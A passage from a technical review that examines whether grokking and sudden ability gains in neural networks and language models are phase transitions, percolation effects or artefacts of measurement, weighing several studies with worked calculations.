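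The wait to cross a barrier of height H is roughly proportional to exp(H/T), where T is the strength of the noise. If H/T is 10, doubling the noise shortens the wait about 150-fold. In the two-weight network, by contrast, a disturbance that doubled the starting strength would shorten a wait of 6.9 units by only 0.35 units.

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, tested how training noise affects a small transformer. Each string in the training data had several possible answers, and two extra characters determined which was right. The network soon learned the set of possible answers but did not use the extra characters for thousands of steps, then suddenly began to. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002, which also makes training noisier, lengthened the delay from 2,100 steps to 7,550.

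This is the opposite of what barrier crossing predicts, and it does not fit the simplest version of slow escape either, since larger steps should cover the same ground sooner. Sahasrabudhe suggests that noise acts mostly along steep directions and keeps the network from following the gentle slope out. The curvature of the loss supports this. During the plateau, it was about 2.8 in the steepest direction and −0.005 in the downhill one, and the negative value shows that the network was at a saddle rather than in a valley. The evidence on noise is weaker, because most settings had only one run and repeated runs at the same setting varied widely. Batch size had a less consistent effect. Networks needed the most examples with the smallest batches, but the largest batches were not the most efficient.

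The starting weights and the spread of waiting times favour slow escape in the parity experiments, where Barak and colleagues saw no runs succeed early by luck. The effect of system size is harder to interpret. In Sahasrabudhe's experiment, the wait grew roughly as the 1.2 power of the number of examples, far more slowly than an exponential. But in Barak and colleagues' simplified network, the plateau takes up a growing share of training as the task gets larger. The network's learning curve would therefore sharpen with size if plotted against the fraction of training completed, as at a phase transition, even though the network has no barrier to cross.

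A small change in the training method can turn one kind of plateau into the other. The simplified loss used earlier for Ziyin and Ueda's network with two hidden layers is b⁶ − 4b³ + γb², where γ is the penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a network that starts at b = 0.01 escapes slowly. With γ = 0.1, the loss has a hump at about b = 0.017, so the same network slides back to zero and stays there unless noise carries it over the hump. A network that starts at b = 0.02, past the hump, still escapes. Gopalani and Hu trained without such a penalty, so it cannot have caused their plateau.

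The same loss predicts hysteresis. If an experimenter slowly raises the penalty γ on a trained network, the network keeps its solution until γ reaches about 3.57, then collapses to zero. Without noise, lowering the penalty does not bring the solution back at any positive γ. With one hidden layer, the solution shrinks continuously to zero and returns when the penalty falls, provided some tiny weight remains to grow from and the experimenter waits long enough. Comparing the two networks under this procedure would test the barrier account directly.

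Some networks also lose an ability after gaining it, which simple saddle escape does not predict. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) reports transformers that solved a parity task and later fell back. To test whether step size mattered, the researchers compared pairs of runs, lowering the learning rate in one run of each pair after it first succeeded. In 32 pairs only the constant-rate run fell back, and in 5 only the lowered-rate run did. Noise may have carried the networks back over a barrier, but steps that are too large can also push a network out of a good solution when there is no second valley nearby.

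## Is grokking a phase transition?

The training loss is still high during the plateaus described above. In grokking, it is already close to zero before the test loss falls, so gradient descent has only a very weak slope to follow. In Power and colleagues' division network, the loss on the test half of the table rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall.

Long delays were typical near the smallest amount of data that worked. With more data, test accuracy followed training accuracy more closely. On some tables, networks never generalised within the step limit. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example, networks trained on up to 95% of the table only memorised their training data. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training method. But the division network showed the delay without weight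 decay, so weight decay is not essential to it.

### The circuit for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible input pairs with strong weight decay. Each step used all the training data, so one step was one epoch. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

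The network treats addition as rotation. It turns each number a into an angle of 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency, and it represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the angles for a and b with identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over the frequencies in use. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1, which is hardly a difference. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6.

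Nanda and colleagues confirmed the circuit by removing components of the network's outputs. The loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five.

They could then follow the circuit through training with two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when the outputs keep only the five frequencies, and it falls as the circuit improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the outputs lose those frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit. Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training examples without using the circuit. From then until epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, but the test loss stayed flat. It dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the weights that held the memorised answers.

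A simple calculation shows why accuracy can lag behind the circuit's growth. Suppose the circuit raises the right answer's score by g, while the memorising weights add random amounts, with a standard deviation of 1, to the scores of all 113 answers on unseen inputs. The right answer has the highest score 8% of the time when g is 1 and 91% of the time when g is 4. Steady growth in g, or a steady decline in the size of the random amounts, therefore produces a steep rise in accuracy.

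This is strong evidence that the network had been changing usefully for thousands of epochs before its test accuracy rose. But both measures are calculated from the final network's frequencies, so nobody could have calculated them before the rise. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general theory of when the rise will happen.

### The size of the weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. Plotted against the norm, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training examples but do badly on new ones until its weights shrink into the range where test loss is low. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks.

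The account gives a plausible time scale. With the learning rate and weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used, a weight that no training example supports shrinks to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. If the memorising weights have to shrink severalfold, this decay could explain a delay of several thousand steps without a barrier. Training examples that still depend on those weights will slow the process further.

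Grokking also occurs in much simpler models. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts the output for a new input from the known outputs of similar inputs. Neither has neurons, so an explanation based on neurons acquiring new features cannot cover every case.

### A first-order theory

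*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) calculates the equilibrium state of networks trained with weight decay and random noise. The control parameters are the number of examples, the noise level and the network's width. The order parameter measures how closely a single neuron's incoming weights line up with a feature of the target.

For modular addition, the free energy of a neuron contains the second, fourth and sixth powers of the strength of its response to a given frequency. The fourth-power term is negative and grows in magnitude as the noise falls. Landau's function has this form when it produces a first-order transition, with one valley at zero and others away from zero. Rubin and colleagues chose the sixth-power term, an extra penalty on large weights, to simplify the calculation, but report similar behaviour with a more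 natural penalty.

Some neurons switch before others. Each neuron that acquires the feature reduces the network's error, so the next neuron to acquire it brings less benefit. The two valleys therefore stay almost equally deep over a range of noise levels, with some neurons in each, much as water and vapour coexist in a container while the vapour condenses. For addition modulo 401, this mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to 0.227 and ends at 0.175, and the error falls by 30% in between.

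Rubin and colleagues tested the theory by training 200 networks at each of several sizes on a different target, a linear function plus a smaller cubic term. The smallest networks had 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As all three numbers grew together, the point where networks began to learn the cubic term, at a noise variance of about 0.18, became sharper, and the spread of the neurons' order parameter approached the predicted one. For modular addition, they solved the equations numerically and compared the result with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov.

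The sharpening with size is good evidence for a transition in what the neurons represent. It is weaker evidence about grokking, because the theory replaces the training examples with an average over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance, although they observed the gap in networks trained on limited data. Like the other equilibrium theories, their theory does not predict how long a network will memorise before it generalises.

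### A landscape without a barrier

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for the barrier that normally accompanies a first-order transition. They measured entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that share a given training loss and test accuracy. If generalising settings had an entropy 50 units higher than memorising settings with the same training loss, they would take up about 5 × 10²¹ times as much volume.

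Ordinary sampling would hardly ever visit the rare settings. Zhang and colleagues used a method that steers away from combinations of loss and accuracy it has already visited, so that it eventually visits rare and common ones equally often. They applied it to a one-layer transformer trained on half of a table modulo 67. In the two tasks the network could learn, they found no dip in entropy between memorising and generalising at low training loss. The most common settings at low loss generalised well, far better than those that ordinary training passed through. In a third task, which the network could not learn, even the most common settings failed.

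Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition and compare it to the relaxation of a glass. A liquid cooled very quickly solidifies in a disordered arrangement, then slowly shifts towards a more stable one. Similarly, training reaches a low loss so fast that the network gets stuck among settings that memorise the training data, where the gradients are too small to move it quickly. When they held the weight norm at 30, grokking largely disappeared and training stayed close to the most common settings throughout.

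They also built a training method, WanD, that imitates the sampling procedure. With WanD, the network generalised in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, although its weight norm rose to about 175. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a network must shrink its weights to generalise, but it does not show whether shrinking weights cause the delay in ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues offer one argument against a first-order transition that the test accuracy of the most common settings changes continuously with the training loss, which corresponds to energy. This argument is weak because the order parameter at a first-order transition jumps as the temperature changes but can change smoothly with energy. When ice melts at 0°C, for example, the share of liquid rises steadily as heat flows in.

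The absence of a barrier is better evidence, but the map has only two coordinates, so it would not show a barrier between settings with similar loss and accuracy. It would also not show the many small barriers that slow the relaxation of a real glass. Zhang and colleagues leave a quantitative comparison with real glasses to later work, so for now the glass is an analogy.

### A deliberate trap

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, take the opposite view, that a network waits in a metastable state until noise carries it over a barrier. They used a linear network with three layers and 170 weights, whose task contained a strong feature and a slightly weaker one. If λ is the strength with which the network has learned a feature, s is the feature's true strength and β is the weight decay, the loss for that feature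 is

loss(λ) = (λ − s)²/2 + (3β/2) · λ^(2/3)

Zero is a valley for any positive penalty, as in Ziyin and Ueda's networks with two or more hidden layers. The weaker feature (s = 0.8) has a second valley when β is below about 0.35.

Ersoy and Wiesner created the trap deliberately by training the network with a penalty strong enough to erase the weaker feature, then lowering the penalty so that the network could relearn it. Relearning took about 5,500 epochs, whereas a network with a random start encountered no barrier and learned the feature in about 10. When they erased both features, recovery came in two stages and took more than 10,000 epochs. The experiment shows that a barrier can cause a long wait and an abrupt improvement, but not that ordinary training encounters one.

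The rule for barrier crossing given earlier, exp(H/T), implies that the logarithm of the wait should rise linearly with 1/T, with a slope equal to the barrier height H. In chemistry this is called the Arrhenius law. Here the noise T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner measured waiting times at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, with 50 seeds at each. A straight line fitted the logarithms of these times with an R² of 0.991. This fit is less decisive than it looks, because a straight line through the same five settings would still give an R² of about 0.91 if the wait were simply inversely proportional to the learning rate, as in slow drift without a barrier. Varying the batch size as well would separate the two explanations better, because it changes the noise but not the step size.

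The fitted barrier height is 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated for the easiest way out of the trapped state. They attribute the difference to the many directions in which the network can move, but in their formula that correction shifts the line without changing its slope. The penalty is also uncertain, since the text gives 0.32 for the main experiment but the plot's caption gives 0.03. By their formula, the trapped state is the better of the two states when the penalty is above about 0.295, and the barrier is almost negligible when the penalty is 0.03.

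Another experiment came closer to grokking. With only 25 training examples, the test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply towards it. But a linear network cannot memorise such data, and its training error fell at the same time as its test error, whereas in grokking the training error falls long before.

### The finite-size test

Bi and colleagues asked whether the boundary between memorising and generalising sharpens as the task grows. They trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes (from 53 to 251) and 10 training fractions, then repeated the test with six primes up to 397 and 11 fractions between 0.36 and 0.46. The 50 networks in each combination had the same training examples and differed only in their seeds.

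Their order parameter m is the logarithm of the variance in the five leading directions of the network's internal activity divided by the variance in all the others. It is 0 if the five directions hold half of the variance and 2.2 if they hold 90%. To locate a transition, they calculated a version of the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets mean an average over the 50 seeds. If all runs have the same m, U is 2/3. If m varies in a bell curve around zero, U is 0. Away from a transition, enlarging the system moves U towards the value typical of its phase. At a critical point the fluctuations look alike at every size, so the curves of U for different sizes cross there. The values 2/3 and 0 don't carry over directly to Bi and colleagues' measure, which is not symmetric around zero, so they relied only on the crossing.

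The curves crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in the first set and 0.418 in the second. Estimates from different pairs of primes spanned a range of 0.057 in the first set and 0.019 in the second, and showed no significant drift with size. In the original sweeps, multiplication crossed at 0.431 and addition at 0.411. Their closeness is reassuring because, as Power and colleagues point out, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to addition with the numbers relabelled. Subtraction crossed at 0.465.

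A curve that keeps growing with the prime fitted the peak in variation between seeds better than one that levels off. The difference on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models, was 11.4 points in the first set and 16.8 in the second. With one peak for each of six primes, a difference of 16.8 points means that the curve that levels off had about 16 times the squared error. This is substantial evidence against a simple saturating crossover, although six peaks cannot rule out leveling off at larger primes.

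The order of the transition is less clear. If one run in ten has m = 3 and the rest have m = 0, U is −2.3, so a deepening negative dip in U can indicate two competing states. Extrapolated to infinite size, the lowest value of U was close to 0 in the first set but −0.67 ± 0.11 in the second. However, U depends on fourth powers of m, so a few extreme runs can also make it negative, and the runs did not separate into two groups.

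Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last 40 checkpoints of each run, so these results describe the state networks reach at the end of training and don't test whether they reach it abruptly. The boundary could also depend on the limit of 40,000 steps. With 40% of the table and 512 examples per step, a network sees each example about 18,000 times when the prime is 53 but only about 325 times when it is 397. Some networks near the boundary, where learning is slowest, may have needed more time. Repeating the runs for the largest primes with a much higher limit would show whether the crossing stays near 0.4.

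### Rates instead of single runs

A single run near such a boundary is weak evidence, so Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how many seeds generalise in a transformer with 11,856 weights. For a·b + c·d modulo 10, none of five seeds succeeded with 10% of the possible inputs, three did with 20%, and all five did with 40%. With modulus 7 and the same range of inputs, all three seeds succeeded with only 10%. The threshold thus rose with the number of possible answers. Bi and colleagues found it steady, but the two results are compatible because enlarging the prime in their task also enlarges the table of inputs.

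The share of seeds that generalised depended strongly on weight decay. For a + b modulo 10, it was 20% without weight decay, 90% at a strength of 0.1 and zero at a strength of 1. A network's failure to grok a task may therefore reflect the settings more than the task.

Ootani also repeated runs with the same seed but a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and hence the rounding. The outcome changed for 49 of 300 seeds (16%), though the total number of successes barely changed, from 74 to 81. About 38% of outcomes would have changed if they had all been redrawn at random, so the seed still had considerable influence. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics card, with different settings, changed 19 of 100 outcomes, not far below the 25% expected if all had been redrawn at random.

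Ootani counted any run that reached 70% accuracy on unseen inputs as grokking, and in the typical runs shown, accuracy on unseen inputs closely followed training accuracy. The results are therefore better evidence about whether a network generalises than about a long delay before it does. The small networks' representations of digits also did not form the circles that Nanda and colleagues found, perhaps because the networks used only 16 numbers to represent each digit.

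### Avalanches in the gradient

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, claims that grokking shows self-organised criticality. The claim rests on cascades that ordinary training does not contain. Wang adds a rule borrowed from a model of earthquakes:

1. At a training step, take the gradient for each of the network's N weights.
2. Link the weights in a graph generated at random, which has nothing to do with the network's own connections.
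3. Treat the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients as active. Each passes 30% of its gradient to its neighbours in the graph.
4. Any weight now above the threshold is active in the next round. Stop when none is, or after 20 rounds.

The size of a cascade is the total number of activations. Wang compared networks with 81 to 2,001 weights and fitted the size of the largest cascade to N^D. The exponent D rose from 0.90 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 afterwards. Uncorrelated random gradients gave 0.99.

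The task was XOR, in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has only four input patterns, and Wang used all four for both training and testing. The networks learned abruptly, but the experiment could not show delayed generalisation because it had no separate test examples. In this experiment, the redistributed gradients also fed back into training.

The exponent D is hard to interpret as a critical exponent. A tenth of the weights are active at the start by definition, and no weight can be active more than 20 times, so a cascade always has between about N/10 and 20N activations. D must therefore approach 1 as N grows, regardless of how the network behaves. A value of 1.20 over Wang's range means that the largest cascade, divided by the number of weights, was about 1.9 times as large in the biggest network as in the smallest. This growth may reflect a real change in how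 the gradients are correlated, but it cannot continue indefinitely. Wang also describes the critical behaviour as brief, whereas self-organised criticality should hold a system near its critical point.

A companion study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), measured the exponent in transformers that learned addition modulo 59 from 80% of the table. This task does have separate test examples, but the exponent moved the other way, from 1.12 to 0.92. Wang suggests that D = 1 is a critical state that attracts both kinds of network from opposite sides. But neither kind stays at D = 1, and random gradients also give that value.

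The companion study has better controls:

- Wang calculated the cascades on copies of the gradients, leaving training alone. The exponent differed by up to 0.14 for addition. This is smaller than the total change of 0.20, but larger than the distance of either phase from 1.
- Networks that never generalised kept an exponent above 1. This comparison set included other network sizes, which could affect the fit.
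- Addition modulo 47 gave a similar pattern.
- The crossing appeared only after Wang rescaled each run's time by the epoch at which it generalised. In ordinary training time, the exponent did not cross 1.

These controls make it more likely that gradients change in some consistent way around grokking, which might be useful as an early signal. They do not show that cascades cause grokking. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same rule to language models and treats it as a diagnostic, not as a mechanism of training.

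### Where the accounts conflict

A network's final state can change sharply at a threshold amount of data even if the network changes gradually during training. Similarly, water has a sharp freezing point, but ice can take hours to spread through a lake. Bi and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues study which state a network ends up in, while Nanda and colleagues tracked a network during training. The slow growth of the circuit is therefore compatible with a phase transition in the final state. However, such a transition does not explain why test accuracy rises steeply during a run.

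Bi and colleagues' failure to find two groups of runs is also weaker evidence against the first-order theory than it might seem. In Rubin and colleagues' mixed phase, a single network has some neurons in each of the two states. If the network is wide, the share of neurons in each state should be about the same in nearly every run, so the runs would form one group. A more direct test would be to look for two groups of neurons inside Bi and colleagues' networks near a training fraction of 0.4.

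The disagreement about barriers is harder to reconcile. Ersoy and Wiesner's explanation requires a barrier and noise to cross it, while Zhang and colleagues found no barrier in a standard grokking task. Nanda and colleagues' results favour the second view. Their networks grokked in all five seeds although every step used the whole training set, which removes the noise from choosing examples at random. Without noise, Ersoy and Wiesner's formula gives an infinite wait. The optimiser can still perturb the weights in other ways, so this doesn't settle the matter, but slow drift doesn't require such perturbations. Noise-driven escape may still explain delays in some networks, particularly deep ones with strong weight decay.

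None of these experiments tested whether grokking shows hysteresis as the amount of data changes. The upward and downward sweep suggested earlier for Lavie and colleagues' attention layer would test this if it started from a network that had memorised its data.

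## Can an ability appear when its component skills connect?

In most of the grokking experiments, the network had a single rule to learn. Many abilities instead depend on combining pieces of knowledge that a network learned separately. According to the percolation account, such an ability could appear suddenly once enough of the pieces are linked. This would be the same transition as in the random graph described earlier, where adding links one at a time eventually produces a giant component. A network could therefore learn at a steady pace and still improve sharply on tasks that need long chains of links.

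### An artificial language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) tested this account on small transformers that learned an artificial language. The language has a fixed grammar and a vocabulary that includes 900 entities (nouns) and 18,000 descriptive properties, divided evenly among ten classes. An entity can take only the properties of its own class, much as "tall" can describe a man but not a telephone. The training sentences pair each entity with only 15% of the properties its class allows.

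The networks trained mainly on writing sentences freely, and partly on two narrower tasks: unscrambling a sentence and writing one that uses given words. Every training step used new sentences, so training time also measures the amount of data.

The networks learned in three stages. They began to write grammatical sentences within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, their pairing of nouns with verbs jumped from almost never right to almost always right. Their choice of descriptive properties stayed slightly above 10% correct, the chance rate with ten classes, until several thousand steps into training, then climbed to 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a network that had only memorised pairs would have scored about 15% when this climb began and never more than 20%, so the networks were apparently inferring pairs they had never seen.

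### Linking entities through shared properties

Lubana and colleagues explain the third stage with a bipartite graph, which has two kinds of node and links only between different kinds. The nodes are entities and properties, and each link is a pair that appeared in the network's training data. Suppose "man" appeared with "walk" and "stoic", but "lawyer" only with "walk". A chain of three links then joins "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walk" and "man", so the network could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. If "telephone" appeared only with "ring", no chain joins it to "stoic".

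The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties, and p the probability that the network has seen any given pair. An entity then has about pK links and a property about pE. Going from an entity to its properties, and from those to further entities, multiplies the number of entities reached by about p²EK. As in a branching process, chains can keep growing once this factor exceeds 1, which happens when p exceeds 1/√(EK). There are EK possible pairs, so a giant component appears at about

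number of links = √(EK)

With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, this is about 4,000 links, or 0.25% of the valid pairs. Dividing the words into ten classes gives ten smaller graphs but leaves the total number of links unchanged. At the threshold, the average entity has 4.5 links and four out of five properties have none.

As in the random graph, the giant component's share of the nodes grows continuously from zero. A pair is linked through the giant component only if both its members belong to it. In a large graph with these proportions, the component covers about 2% of valid pairs at 1.1 times the threshold, 18% at 1.5 times and 33% at twice. So even in theory, accuracy should start to climb at the threshold rather than jump to its final value.

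### How well the networks matched the prediction

If the number of pairs seen grows in proportion to training time, the climb should begin at a step proportional to √K. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties. When they divided the training time by √K, the points where the curves for descriptive properties turned upward lined up. As expected, the timing of the grammar and verb stages did not depend on the number of descriptive properties. An earlier version of the paper (Lubana and colleagues, 2024) reports that the square-root scaling also held with 1,800 entities and with two classes.

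This is a success for the theory, which predicted the exponent in advance. But the largest language had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so the theory predicted that the threshold would shift by a factor of only 1.6. Lubana and colleagues judged by eye how well the curves aligned, and for some measures they also rescaled the vertical axis. For one measure, they describe the best exponent as between 0.5 and 1, though closer to 0.5. The curves kept a very similar shape as the number of properties grew, so the experiment tests where the threshold lies but not whether the transition sharpens with size.

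The position of the threshold is harder to explain than its movement. Each training step contains about 32 sentences that describe an entity. If one exposure to a pair were enough, the network would collect 4,000 links in about 125 steps, far earlier than the climb began. For their memorisation estimate, Lubana and colleagues assume that a network needs at least four exposures to learn a pair. That would move the threshold to about 7,300 steps, much closer to the observed timing. But repeat exposures become rarer as the number of properties grows, so the exponent would rise to about 0.85. The simplest version of the theory can therefore match either the exponent or the timing, but not both.

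The theory also leaves much of the learning curve unexplained. The most abrupt gain, in matching nouns with verbs, is unrelated to the threshold. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, the turning point scaled as K^1.5, but the exponent shifted to about 2 with 1,800 entities. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. They also found no practical way to measure the largest cluster inside the networks. The theory is exact only for a learner that can follow chains of any length, which a two-layer transformer may be unable to do.

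### Skills that multiply

A simpler explanation doesn't involve a graph. If a task requires several independent skills at once, its success rate is the product of the skills' success rates. With ten equally good skills, the task's success rate rises from 10% to 90% while each skill's success rate rises only from 79% to 99%.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, found this pattern in networks that generate simple pictures varying in shape, colour and size. Some combinations, such as small blue triangles, were missing from the training data. The networks suddenly became able to draw the missing combinations after gradual progress on the separate features. However, Okawa and colleagues defined accuracy as the product of three scores, one per feature, so the multiplicative pattern is partly built into the measurement. Marking a long answer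 right only if every part is right has a similar effect.

In their simplest model, a network has probability p of learning each skill at each step. The probability that it can do a task requiring n skills by step t is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of learning each missing skill at each step, independently of the others, the probability that it has learned every skill reaches one half at step 69 for one skill, 269 for ten and 495 for a hundred. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 300 steps for both ten and a hundred skills. The rise therefore becomes sharper relative to the time needed to reach one half as the number of skills grows, even though the skills never interact. Sharpening alone cannot distinguish percolation from conjunction, where an ability requires every skill and their probabilities multiply.

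Some theories of language models examine how skills combine and connect. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, treats each piece of text as requiring several randomly chosen skills. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) links two learned skills if they occur in the same text and calculates when a giant component forms. According to *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), once this component forms, a model can combine m skills with probability at least γ^m, where γ is the share of skills in the component.

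If the skills form the kind of random graph described earlier, the lower limit on success at a task requiring four skills is about 0.1% with 1.1 links per node, 12% with 1.5 and 40% with 2. A researcher who tested only this task might place the threshold well above its true value of one link per node. A demanding task could remain almost impossible for some time after the graph of learned regularities percolates, although Zhao describes a capability as appearing if and only if that happens.

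### Data that would separate the two accounts

The way the threshold changes with the size of the graph is more informative than the steepness of the curve. Suppose a network can use a property once it has seen it a fixed number of times, regardless of which entities it appeared with. Doubling the number of properties, K, halves how often each one appears, so the threshold should grow in proportion to K. Over the range Lubana and colleagues tested, it would grow by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.6 under percolation. Their results are closer to 1.6, which is modest evidence against this version of conjunction.

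A stronger test would change which words are paired without changing how often each word appears. In one training set, the pairs would connect a whole class, while in the other, the class would be split into two halves with no pairs between them. If only familiarity with the separate words matters, networks trained on either set should do equally well on pairs that cross the halves. If the percolation explanation is right, networks trained on the divided class should fail on those pairs, and adding a few sentences that link the halves should improve performance on thousands of untrained pairs at once.

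### Learning from one addition problem

Another proposal concerns reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts a problem many times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, to add a single pair of seven-digit numbers in base 7, which carries at 7 instead of 10. Its accuracy on that problem rose steeply. Around the same point, its accuracy on 128 other additions peaked at about 7%, then fell as training continued. Cai and colleagues call this "learning at criticality" and propose that models generalise best at the learning transition.

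A peak of 7% is only about nine of 128 problems. The prompt also explained the whole procedure, including how to carry, so the model did not have to discover the rule from one example. It may instead have learned to follow the instructions more reliably.

Cai and colleagues reported a similar peak in Qwen3-8B, which they trained on Matsubara sums, a type of calculation in quantum field theory that gets harder as a diagram gains loops. After three stages of training on diagrams with up to two loops, the model solved 9.5% of three-loop problems, up from 0.9%. The comparison does not include a model trained past the transition, so it cannot show that stopping at the transition caused the gain. The evidence for a peak comes from two tasks and two models of the same family.

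### A network of concepts

To explain the peak, Cai and colleagues simulated a concept network of 8,000 nodes, each joined at random to five others. A node represents a stretch of text that a language model writes with near certainty, and an attempted solution is a random walk of up to 200 steps from a question to an answer. Training strengthens the links used in successful walks. The model differs from percolation because the nodes are connected from the start and training concentrates the walks on a few links.

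Success in the simulation followed an S-shaped curve. The variation in path length peaked during the rise, and the lengths of long paths followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.16. Cai and colleagues interpret these results as signs of a continuous phase transition.

The power law is weak evidence, because with this exponent a path of 200 steps is only 38% less likely than one of 10. Untrained walks would also give an almost flat distribution, since their chance of first reaching the answer is roughly 1 in 10,000 at nearly every step. Variation in path length can also peak because some walks have found a short route while others are still wandering. Cai and colleagues report only one network size, so they do not test whether the transition sharpens with network size.

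Other experiments with a single training example do not show the same peak. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on one mathematics problem. The model mastered the problem before step 100, but its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 percentage points by step 1,540. With a different problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

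The two results may be compatible, because Wang and colleagues' model could almost solve its training problem from the start, whereas Cai and colleagues' model initially failed at base-7 addition. Wang and colleagues also raised one test score by 27 points by encouraging more varied output, without rewarding right answers. Much of the gain may therefore have come from skills the model already had. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that Qwen and Llama models could learn quickly from one puzzle if they could already solve it sometimes, and that the gain extended only to puzzles of the same type.

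A follow-up, *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), compared a concept network, a transformer with 14,000 weights and a language model with 1.5 billion. All three learned quickly while their solutions got shorter, then slowly while their solutions got longer. Hu and colleagues note that the curves can look quite different with another starting model or number of problems, so a single sharp transition is not a general rule.

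Hu and colleagues propose that training reduces the network to a tree in which many questions reach their answers through a few shared nodes. To test this, they interrupted the slow stage of reinforcement learning and trained the language model to copy its own correct solutions. Its performance dropped abruptly, then recovered quickly when reinforcement learning resumed. In the simulated concept network, the same interruption broke the tree into pieces, which later rejoined. This shows that broken connections can cause a sudden loss in the simulation. In the language model, they could observe only the drop and recovery, which a conflict between the two training methods might also explain.

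## Are sudden gains in large language models effects of measurement?

Even a single skill can seem to appear abruptly if the scoring rule gives credit only when every part of an answer is right. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how far this explains the jumps they see as language models grow.

### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tests on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. In one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, but the version with 13 billion weights scored well above zero. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion weights to do the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer scored no better than guessing, while models with 70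 to 280 billion did far better.

The most persuasive example of a sudden gain is on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 failed it even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later passed with 540 billion weights, without changing either. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given the wrong prediction, and the explanation GPT-3's developers suggested was also wrong.

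Wei and colleagues called such a change a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in behaviour that studying smaller systems would not have revealed. Their definition is much looser than the one physicists use. Their data are also evidence against treating size as the control parameter. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion weights, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not.

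"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" anticipated the objection that strict scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the paper found that the loss improved among small models whose scores stayed flat. But it called strict scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer has only one part.

### The reply of 2023

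Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the models had improved smoothly and that the choice of score had produced the jumps. If a model gets each part of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L parts right with probability p^L. For an answer with 20 parts:

| Chance that each part is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong parts |
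|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
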